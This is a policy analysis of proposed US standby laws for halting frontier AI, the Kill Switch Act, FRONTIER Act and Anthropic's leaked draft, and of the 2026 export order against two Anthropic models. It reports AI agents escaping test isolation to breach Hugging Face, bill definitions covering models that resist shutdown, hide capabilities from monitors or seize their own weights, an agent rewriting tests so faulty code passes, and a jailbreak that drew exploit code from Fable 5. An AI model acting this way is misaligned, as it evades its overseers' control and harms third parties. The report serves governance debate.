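# Standby Legislation to Let Governments Halt Frontier AI Development

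## What standby powers are and why they are proposed for AI

Standby legislation is law passed before a crisis that gives named officials a power they may use only after a stated condition occurs. US law contains many such provisions, which the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) describes as delegations that "remain dormant" until the president formally declares a national emergency. The report cites a Senate committee that in 1973 found some 470 provisions granting extraordinary emergency authority, the vast majority of them standby powers. As early as 1792, Congress let the president call out the militia against insurrections if he first issued a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. George Washington used this power two years later to put down a revolt against the federal whiskey tax.

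Some legislators and researchers now want a power of this kind for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. An official could then issue a halt order requiring a developer to stop training a model, stop running it or cut off access to it. No such law exists in the United States. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the American ones lets an official halt an AI system in operation.

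### The parts of a standby power

A standby power has six parts: the trigger (the event or finding that must come first), the decider, the actions the decider may order, how long the order lasts, who may review it, and the penalty for disobeying it. U.S. federal mine law is an example. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, the trigger is "imminent danger" in a coal or other mine. The decider is an inspector acting for the Secretary of Labor, who needs nobody else's agreement. The inspector determines the area in danger and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from it, except for a few exempt categories of people. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger and its cause are gone. The operator has thirty days to ask an independent commission for review. The commission must offer a hearing without delay, but neither it nor a court may suspend the order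 in the meantime. Under the Code, an operator who knowingly defies the order faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

The same section of the law has a slower track for conditions that do not yet amount to imminent danger but that existing technology cannot fix. On this track the inspector only gives notice. The Secretary then investigates, any interested party can ask for a public hearing, and any order comes at the end of the process. Congress allowed officials to act first and hold the hearing later only under the stricter test of imminent danger.

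Mine inspectors have advantages that an AI official would lack. They can measure the gas and look at the roof, and a mistaken order makes one operator lose some shifts. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who can order an AI shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

Legislators could try to write a trigger that is easier to measure than "danger". LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, drafted one for a hypothetical law against exporting certain risky models. The law would take effect only after the Secretary of Commerce determines that existing software can distinguish covered models from others, with error rates of at most 1 percent and a price of at most $10,000 per check. LawAI acknowledges that nothing in the draft forces the Secretary to make this determination, so a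 reluctant administration could stall for years. A halt power triggered by an official's finding would have the same problem.

A standby power and an order issued under it can end at different times. Either can have a sunset, which is a date on which it ends unless someone renews it. The 1970 law that let the president control wages and prices expired in 1974, whereas presidents can still use the Defense Production Act of 1950.

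### Training, inference and access

How companies make and run models determines what a halt order can usefully stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. In pre-training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. As it does so, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Each of these computations is called a training run. Inference means using the model after training to get answers or actions from it. A developer may run inference for customers over the internet or only for its own staff.

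Stopping a training run prevents the creation of a more capable model but does not affect models that already exist. To stop those, a government would have to order a halt to inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats limits on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government would have to build. An inference order leaves the weights intact, so anyone with a copy and enough chips could start the model again. Cutting off users is narrower still, since the developer can go on running the model in-house. These distinctions already matter in drafting legislation. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the House of Representatives, lists stopping inference, ending user access and shutting a system down as separate actions and does not name stopping a training run.

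An incident in July 2026 shows why it matters which activities a halt order covers. According to Perez, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards, when some 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and escaped to the open internet. (An agent is a model with access to tools such as a browser or a code shell, so it can take actions as well as answer questions.) About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Only an order to stop inference, the running of trained models, would have stopped these agents. An order to cut off users would have changed nothing because the agents were serving no customers, and an order against new training runs would not have helped because the models were already running.

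Training and inference partly overlap. When a developer rewards a model for good answers, the model has to produce answers during training, so a ban on "inference" would need to specify whether it covers that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so an order aimed only at huge pre-training runs could let much of this progress continue.

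### Speed and its dangers

The main argument for legislating in advance is that a crisis may not leave time to do it later. An AI agent can do serious damage within hours. AI also already does some AI research, and Barnett and colleagues worry about systems that could automate all of it, creating a feedback loop in which capabilities rise quickly and governments have less time to prepare. Legislation moves far more slowly. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a federal AI safety bill that two members of the House negotiated for months. In July 2026 it was still a discussion draft and had not been introduced.

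A standby law lets legislators settle who should decide on a halt, and on what grounds, before an emergency, so that officials then only have to establish the facts. Bullock cites the government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, which officials improvised from export law, as an example of acting without one. In Bullock's view, the response was heavy-handed, relied on authorities that nobody had designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. The same concern about lack of preparation applies to staff and equipment. Christoph Winter and Bullock argue in a LawAI essay that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, and Barnett and colleagues rate many of the technical tools for a halt as far from ready.

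Still, the problem in July was a lack of information rather than of legal authority. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, an official with even a well-drafted halt power would not have known whom to order to do what. This is a reason to pair any such power with monitoring and mandatory incident reports, which Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's US policy director, called for in August 2026.

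Critics of fast halt powers fear error and abuse. Stopping a machine can itself cause a disaster, and Perez gives the example of an oil train parked above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. When its locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. But the engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people. A sudden shutdown might also harm a hospital or an electricity company that has built a model into its operations, and officials acting in a hurry are unlikely to know everywhere a model is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk useless or harmful measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

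The worry about abuse has a recent precedent outside AI. In February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency so that he could use a dormant power to fund a border wall, which Congress had just expressly refused to fund, as the Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) recounts in a later update. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the June order, describes the order as a new instrument of state power that can switch off a working AI system "at once and unilaterally". Even people who favor a halt power share some of this unease. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

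Much of this disagreement depends on what officials do when they have no tailored law. If they hold back, a standby law creates a new power that someone can abuse, but if they improvise, it mostly adds conditions to what they would have done anyway. The June order is evidence that officials improvise, but it is only one case, and a clear statute might also make them quicker to act.

### How Congress delegates a power and what courts can check

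An American president or agency generally needs a statute to order a company to stop doing something lawful. The statute names the official who may act, the condition for acting and what the official may require, and Congress can later amend or repeal it. Presidents have disagreed about whether they need this permission. Theodore Roosevelt thought he could do whatever the nation needed unless the law forbade it, while his successor, William Howard Taft, held that every presidential power had to trace back to some specific grant. On AI, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, concluded that the administration had no authority to make developers submit their models for vetting. An executive order cannot supply that authority, because it has to draw on powers the president already holds.

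Congress may give the power to the president or to an agency. Many presidential powers become available together when the president declares a national emergency, although since the National Emergencies Act of 1976 the president has had to specify which ones the declaration activates. The Brennan Center counts 137 powers that such a declaration may make available. An agency's power usually depends on a narrower finding, such as one about a particular mine or type of aircraft, and the agency must be able to support that finding with facts.

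A company that objects to an agency's order can go to court, usually after the order has taken effect. In this process, called judicial review, the judge decides whether the statute gave the official this power, whether the official followed the required procedure and had reasonable support for the decision, and whether the order violates the Constitution. The judge does not make a new judgment about whether the model is dangerous.

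The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling shows both the power and the limits of judicial review. The Department of the Interior imposed it for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. A federal district court blocked it, faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt because, as Perez explains, the injunction applied only to the first order.

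Vague wording is also legally risky. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. Shutting down a model with hundreds of millions of users could well be such a decision. Bullock warns that courts have grown skeptical of agencies that read large powers into general language. This is one of the better arguments for a statute that explicitly mentions AI.

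### Licensing and bans

A standby power leaves an activity lawful until an official finds that the trigger has occurred, so the government has to justify the halt. Under a licensing system, the developer needs permission before it starts and has to show that the model is safe enough. A permanent ban prohibits the activity outright, without requiring a finding about any particular model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something close to this, a ban on artificial superintelligence together with a temporary pause on advanced development.

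Licensing is more burdensome than a standby power in ordinary times, because every developer faces delay and paperwork even if nothing ever goes wrong. But it also gives the government regular information about new models. Without that information, which a standby power does not itself provide, officials may never learn that the trigger has occurred. In practice the two overlap. Whoever grants a license can usually suspend it, as California did in 2023 with Cruise's driverless-taxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Conversely, Bullock calls the June 2026 order "a de facto licensing regime". A company that must satisfy officials before restoring a model is in much the same position as one that must satisfy them before launching it.

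No government body in the United States has yet used an AI-specific standby halt law, so most evidence about how one would work is indirect. The bills before Congress show what officials would be allowed to do. The June order is the only real case, and it relied on a law written for exports. Governments have long used comparable powers in public health, finance and regulated industries, and courts have ruled on a number of them. Formal reasoning can clarify how many bodies should have to agree to a halt and how sure they should be, though the answers depend on the assumptions. Counts of past emergencies give some idea of how often such powers stay in force after the emergency ends. Polls and congressional votes measure support, not whether a halt would work.

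## What the bills before Congress would authorize

Two bills before the House of Representatives would create a standby power to halt frontier AI. Their sponsors introduced both on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. A draft bill by the AI company Anthropic, which leaked in October, would leave the decision to a federal court.

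| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A model presents a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| Decider | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an Under Secretary for AI Security | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce petitions it |
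| Actions | Any proportionate step, such as stopping inference, cutting off users or shutting the system down | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | Blocking release or use |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 45 days at first |
| Review | The Secretary reconsiders, then the D.C. Circuit | Hearing at Commerce, then the federal district court in Washington | The court makes the original decision, without deference to Commerce |
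| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for willful violations | Amounts still open |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the Kill Switch Act. A U.S. Congress draft stamped July 13 sets out its clauses, and the U.S. Congress record shows that the bill was introduced ten days later as H.R. 9917. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the same structure but is too general to show whether any clause changed before the bill was introduced.

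The draft covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company running the system must also offer it to outsiders, for example as an online service, and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The draft would therefore not cover a powerful model that a laboratory builds and keeps in-house. It might also exclude a newly released model if "such technology" means that particular system, since the model will have earned nothing the year before. The Secretary must update these definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, so officials could add or remove exclusions.

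Even before an emergency, companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The timetable is a little odd because the binding rules are due after 90 days, but the voluntary technical standards for shutting a system down are due only after 180.

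The emergency power depends on one of four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
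- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The draft calls this a loss-of-control scenario and gives examples, such as changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws). Only the item about deaths and damage requires any harm. The loss-of-control item is very broad. A coding agent that rewrites a test so its own faulty program passes is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and a Secretary who wanted to act against its developer could call that a covered incident. The main limit on the Secretary is that the ordered action must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

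Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their consent. The company must then preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department checks compliance by audit or inspection. The Secretary must also report the order to Congress, though the draft sets no deadline for the report.

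A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. Unlike mine-safety law, the draft does not forbid judges to suspend an order during a challenge, so they could presumably do so under their ordinary powers. However, nothing requires them to act quickly.

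After notice and a hearing, a company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, one day's maximum fine would equal 4 percent of its annual revenue from the technology. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

### Prevention, training runs and expiry

The Secretary can act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The sponsors and their allies describe a more preventive power. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The words "credible risk" appear in the draft's passage on the technical capabilities companies should maintain, not in the emergency power.

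This matters most for misuse by people. Suppose a developer's tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. No incident would have occurred, and the testing exclusion would rule out the evidence. The Secretary would have to wait until someone used the model and ten people died. The problem is smaller for loss of control, because concealment or resistance to shutdown is enough even without victims. The sponsors also present the bill as an answer to the June order against two Anthropic models, but they say the concern was how good those models were at hacking, which would not count as an incident under the bill.

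It is less clear whether the Secretary could stop a training run. The draft does not list this action, but it says an order "may include" the listed ones, so the Secretary could argue that other proportionate steps are allowed. A developer would answer that every listed action concerns a system already in use, that the definitions cover technology that companies offer to customers, and that courts expect clear authorization for decisions this large. If Congress could remove the doubt by adding two words, I would not expect officials to rely on the Secretary's reading in an emergency.

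Orders also have no expiry date. The Secretary never has to make a new finding to keep an order in force, and doesn't have to lift it once the developer has fixed the problem. A company could argue that an order is no longer proportionate once the danger has passed, but the draft provides no procedure for making that argument after the 60-day period to petition the court ends.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify

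The sponsors cite the breach as a reason for the bill, so it is a fair test of the wording. OpenAI attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol working with a more capable model that the company had not yet released, as the news site PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI is large enough for the bill to cover it, but the unreleased model might fall outside the bill because the company was not offering that model to anyone.

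No deaths or damage near $100 million are known, which leaves concealment and loss of control as possible grounds. The draft's definition of loss of control depends on what goal the system was pursuing, so the agents' escape onto the internet may not meet it, though most people would call that a loss of control. If the agents were still trying to do well on a hacking test, OpenAI could argue that they pursued the intended goal by unintended means. The Secretary could reply that the definition's examples include altering safety restrictions without authorization, which is close to what an agent does when it breaks out of isolation.

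The draft's exclusion for testing might apply, because the agents escaped during a test. But the draft requires red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment" and simulate real-world conditions. The environment was no longer controlled once the agents were on the open internet, and Hugging Face's computers were not a simulation. OpenAI would have a better argument under the words "other structured testing", which the draft neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. Its lawyers could argue that the exercise was still a test even after the agents escaped.

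I think the breach would probably qualify, since the opposite reading would exempt the accidents that dangerous tests cause. But a company facing a shutdown would have a reasonable argument that it doesn't, and litigation could outlast the emergency. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that says conduct affecting people or computers outside the test does not count as testing.

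Even with a clear trigger, an order would have come too late to stop this intrusion because OpenAI took so long to trace it. The order could still have kept the models offline until OpenAI repaired its isolation measures.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is mainly about transparency and outside audits, but its section 8 contains a much more detailed halt power than the Kill Switch Act's. Section 8 avoids all three gaps because the Secretary of Commerce can act before an incident, can suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, and can do so only for limited periods.

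The power applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever the developer earns. Officials may raise this threshold but not lower it, which could become a problem if better methods make models below it dangerous. They may use the power when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending", so officials need not show that the harm itself is about to happen.

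An order would normally go through two stages, provisional and final. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the developer that chance promptly after issuing the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

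A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift the order early if the danger passes or the developer meets the stated conditions. An order also covers models derived from the original, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning the model or training a new one largely on its outputs.

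Except on constitutional claims, courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. A Secretary could abuse this arrangement by halting a model for up to 45 days and letting the order lapse without issuing a final one, which would avoid review on any but constitutional grounds. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order on materially the same facts.

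The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary by an AI policy group, welcomes section 8 but finds the government's means of getting information weak. Only the auditors of the largest developers, roughly five companies, must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, and they have 72 hours to do so. Reports about other developers go to an Under Secretary, who need not pass them on. The bill also appropriates no money and gives Commerce no subpoena power, which an official deciding whether to stop a model would badly need. The Kill Switch Act does include subpoena power.

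The FRONTIER Act would have been more useful for getting the Hugging Face breach reported than for ordering a halt. Canary Institute reads the Act's reporting rules as requiring a report within 72 hours for any escape from a test environment, even if nobody is harmed. Section 8 has no exclusion for testing and covers models that a company uses only in-house. But to order a halt, the Secretary would have had to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which would have been difficult for a breach of one company, even by hundreds of agents.

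The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes section 8 of the FRONTIER Act as the only way any federal actor may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text applies this limit to the president and lets developers sue over orders issued by any other route. However, an official who cited a different national-security reason could argue that the limit did not apply. If Congress passed both bills, it would also have to coordinate them, because the FRONTIER Act blocks other laws from authorizing such halts unless they expressly refer to section 8, and the Kill Switch draft does not.

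Section 8 was a late addition. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, that draft combined several existing bills on subjects from cybersecurity to data-center energy use and would have written the government's AI testing center into law. Canary Institute calls the halt power "genuinely new machinery" by comparison. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

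### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

Politico made Anthropic's unfinished draft public on October 16. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes 37 pages with an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties and time limits. The draft's compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so in principle it reaches smaller models.

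Commerce could use this standby power to block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell judges to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

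Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wants courts to act quickly in emergencies but also wants protection against abuse, and compared the process to existing rules on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, responds that workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He thinks frontier models also need a process in which the halt comes before the argument, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. If Mowshowitz is right about workplace law, going to court need not take long, and how much the government must prove before a judge can act would matter more than whether a judge is involved.

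It is also somewhat unclear what powers would remain. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino maintains that the draft leaves export controls and other national-security authorities in place. Both can be true if the bar applies only to halts justified by catastrophic risk, but then the government could still do much of what it did in June. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's treatment of state laws and says it is open to discussing the court process.

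In November, the company's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, whereas the leaked draft covers release and use. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would apply automatically, without a finding that anything was wrong, so it would not be a standby power. It would give evaluators time to examine the stronger model before it speeds up development. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", and legislators would have to turn the essay's principles into clauses.

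### Bans, compulsory testing and earlier bills

The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a ban and pause outright, so it contains no standby power. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, contains none either. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and bar those that did not from deploying their systems. This is closer to licensing, and a developer that cooperated would not face a separate emergency halt.

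Proposals for an emergency power predate this year's incidents. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that combined licensing with authority to declare an AI emergency and stop dangerous development. That December, a group of senators introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which relied on government review of powerful models before release. Neither bill became law.

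### Objections about security and innovation

Attackers would like to control a mechanism that can shut down a widely used model. A hostile state that took it over could cut off hospitals, banks and government offices at once, and a forged halt order might do the same without any hacking. Telephone networks offer a precedent. American law requires phone companies to maintain systems for court-ordered wiretaps, and the Chinese hacking campaign known as Salt Typhoon reportedly got into some of them.

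The analogy is weaker for the Kill Switch Act than it first appears, because the company keeps the controls and acts on an order. The government gets no remote switch or copy of anyone's keys. Any company that runs a model on its own servers already has some way to stop it. The draft adds risk by requiring dependable, fast controls at every large developer and by sending sensitive details about those controls to one department. It exempts the details from public-records laws but has no procedure for authenticating an order. One would be easy to add, and the rules could also require several employees to approve a shutdown.

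The sponsors' announcement does not answer this objection directly. Supporters argue instead that the lack of a reliable switch is the greater danger. In the announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, says that advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If a model might resist being stopped, a test showing that its developer can stop it is worth more than the developer's assurance. This is a good argument for requiring working controls, but it does not settle who should be able to order their use.

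The other common objection is that a halt power would slow innovation. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and argues that customers will trust controllable systems with more important work. Moran says AI should keep advancing and humans should keep the ability to control it. Obernolte makes a different case for the FRONTIER Act. Quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, he says it concentrates oversight on the largest developers and gives them "clear rules of the road".

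Beall's comparison to brakes fits the mechanism better than the government's power to use it, since drivers operate their own brakes. A business that depends on a model may well want its supplier to be able to stop a malfunction, and still worry that an official could take the model away overnight. But that worry already exists. Mowshowitz argues that the improvised June order damaged American technology's reputation for reliability, and would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court. On that view, the harm to innovation depends heavily on how predictable the power is. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and written findings would give customers some idea of what to expect, whereas under the Kill Switch draft they would have to guess how long an outage might last.

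## The 2026 order against two Anthropic models and the reach of existing law

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models for nearly three weeks because of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He relied on export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations could use it to find and fix security flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests about hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*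 (2026).

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a license for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Foreign persons included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that evening that its older models remained available.

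Access came back in stages. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials almost daily, and on June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this second letter included no comparable exemption for Fable 5. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the models were available again the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

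The episode is good evidence that an order can take a widely used model offline within hours. It helped that Anthropic controlled all public access to the models and chose to obey, and that customers could fall back on its older ones. A developer that resisted would be harder to stop, and an order to one company could not recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The episode also provides very little evidence about halting a training run, because the letter left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models and to train a stronger one. Officials never had to find a training run, stop it or check that it had stayed stopped.

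The order also had some effect on companies that never received one. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge of export controls. He told a House committee in July that developers now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not show their models to the government first (S&P Global, 2026). An executive order of June 2 had made this early access voluntary.

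### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model to bypass its safeguards. The jailbreak, he said, enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export law only after the company refused.

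Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

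Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in this comparison, but it named the models and the tasks, so others could check it. Officials gave the public nothing as specific. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the Amazon report. But the same technique might still have drawn something worse out of Fable 5, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

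The two sides may also have been applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes a test of incremental risk, based on what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has, from a test of capability, under which a dangerous ability is enough even if other models share it. Anthropic's argument about weaker models is strong under the first test but nearly irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks the case for the capability test is stronger than critics admit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The test is also easier to administer, since officials need not track what every other model can do. But almost every frontier model would fail it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable hacking skills.

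No published standard set out which test applied. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but it gave no supporting facts. Four members of the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what evidence the department had, whether it had held other models to the same standard, whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. Two of the signers, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced the two House halt bills five weeks later.

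The lack of a standard also affected allied governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that they had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems and lost it without warning. The order was meant to protect against hacking, but it took a defensive tool away from these allies, at least for a while.

### How an export rule became a halt order

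Congress gave the Commerce Department its power over civilian exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. It usually writes rules for whole classes of items, but it can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular export. The letter binds immediately, with no public notice or comment. In August 2022 the department used one to require the chipmaker NVIDIA to get a license before selling certain AI chips to China and Russia.

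These letters are a standby power, although Congress did not design them for AI. A single department can issue one based on an official's judgment that there is a risk. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler testified that they did not have to approve this letter, and no interagency review took place. The letter to Anthropic was to last "until further notice".

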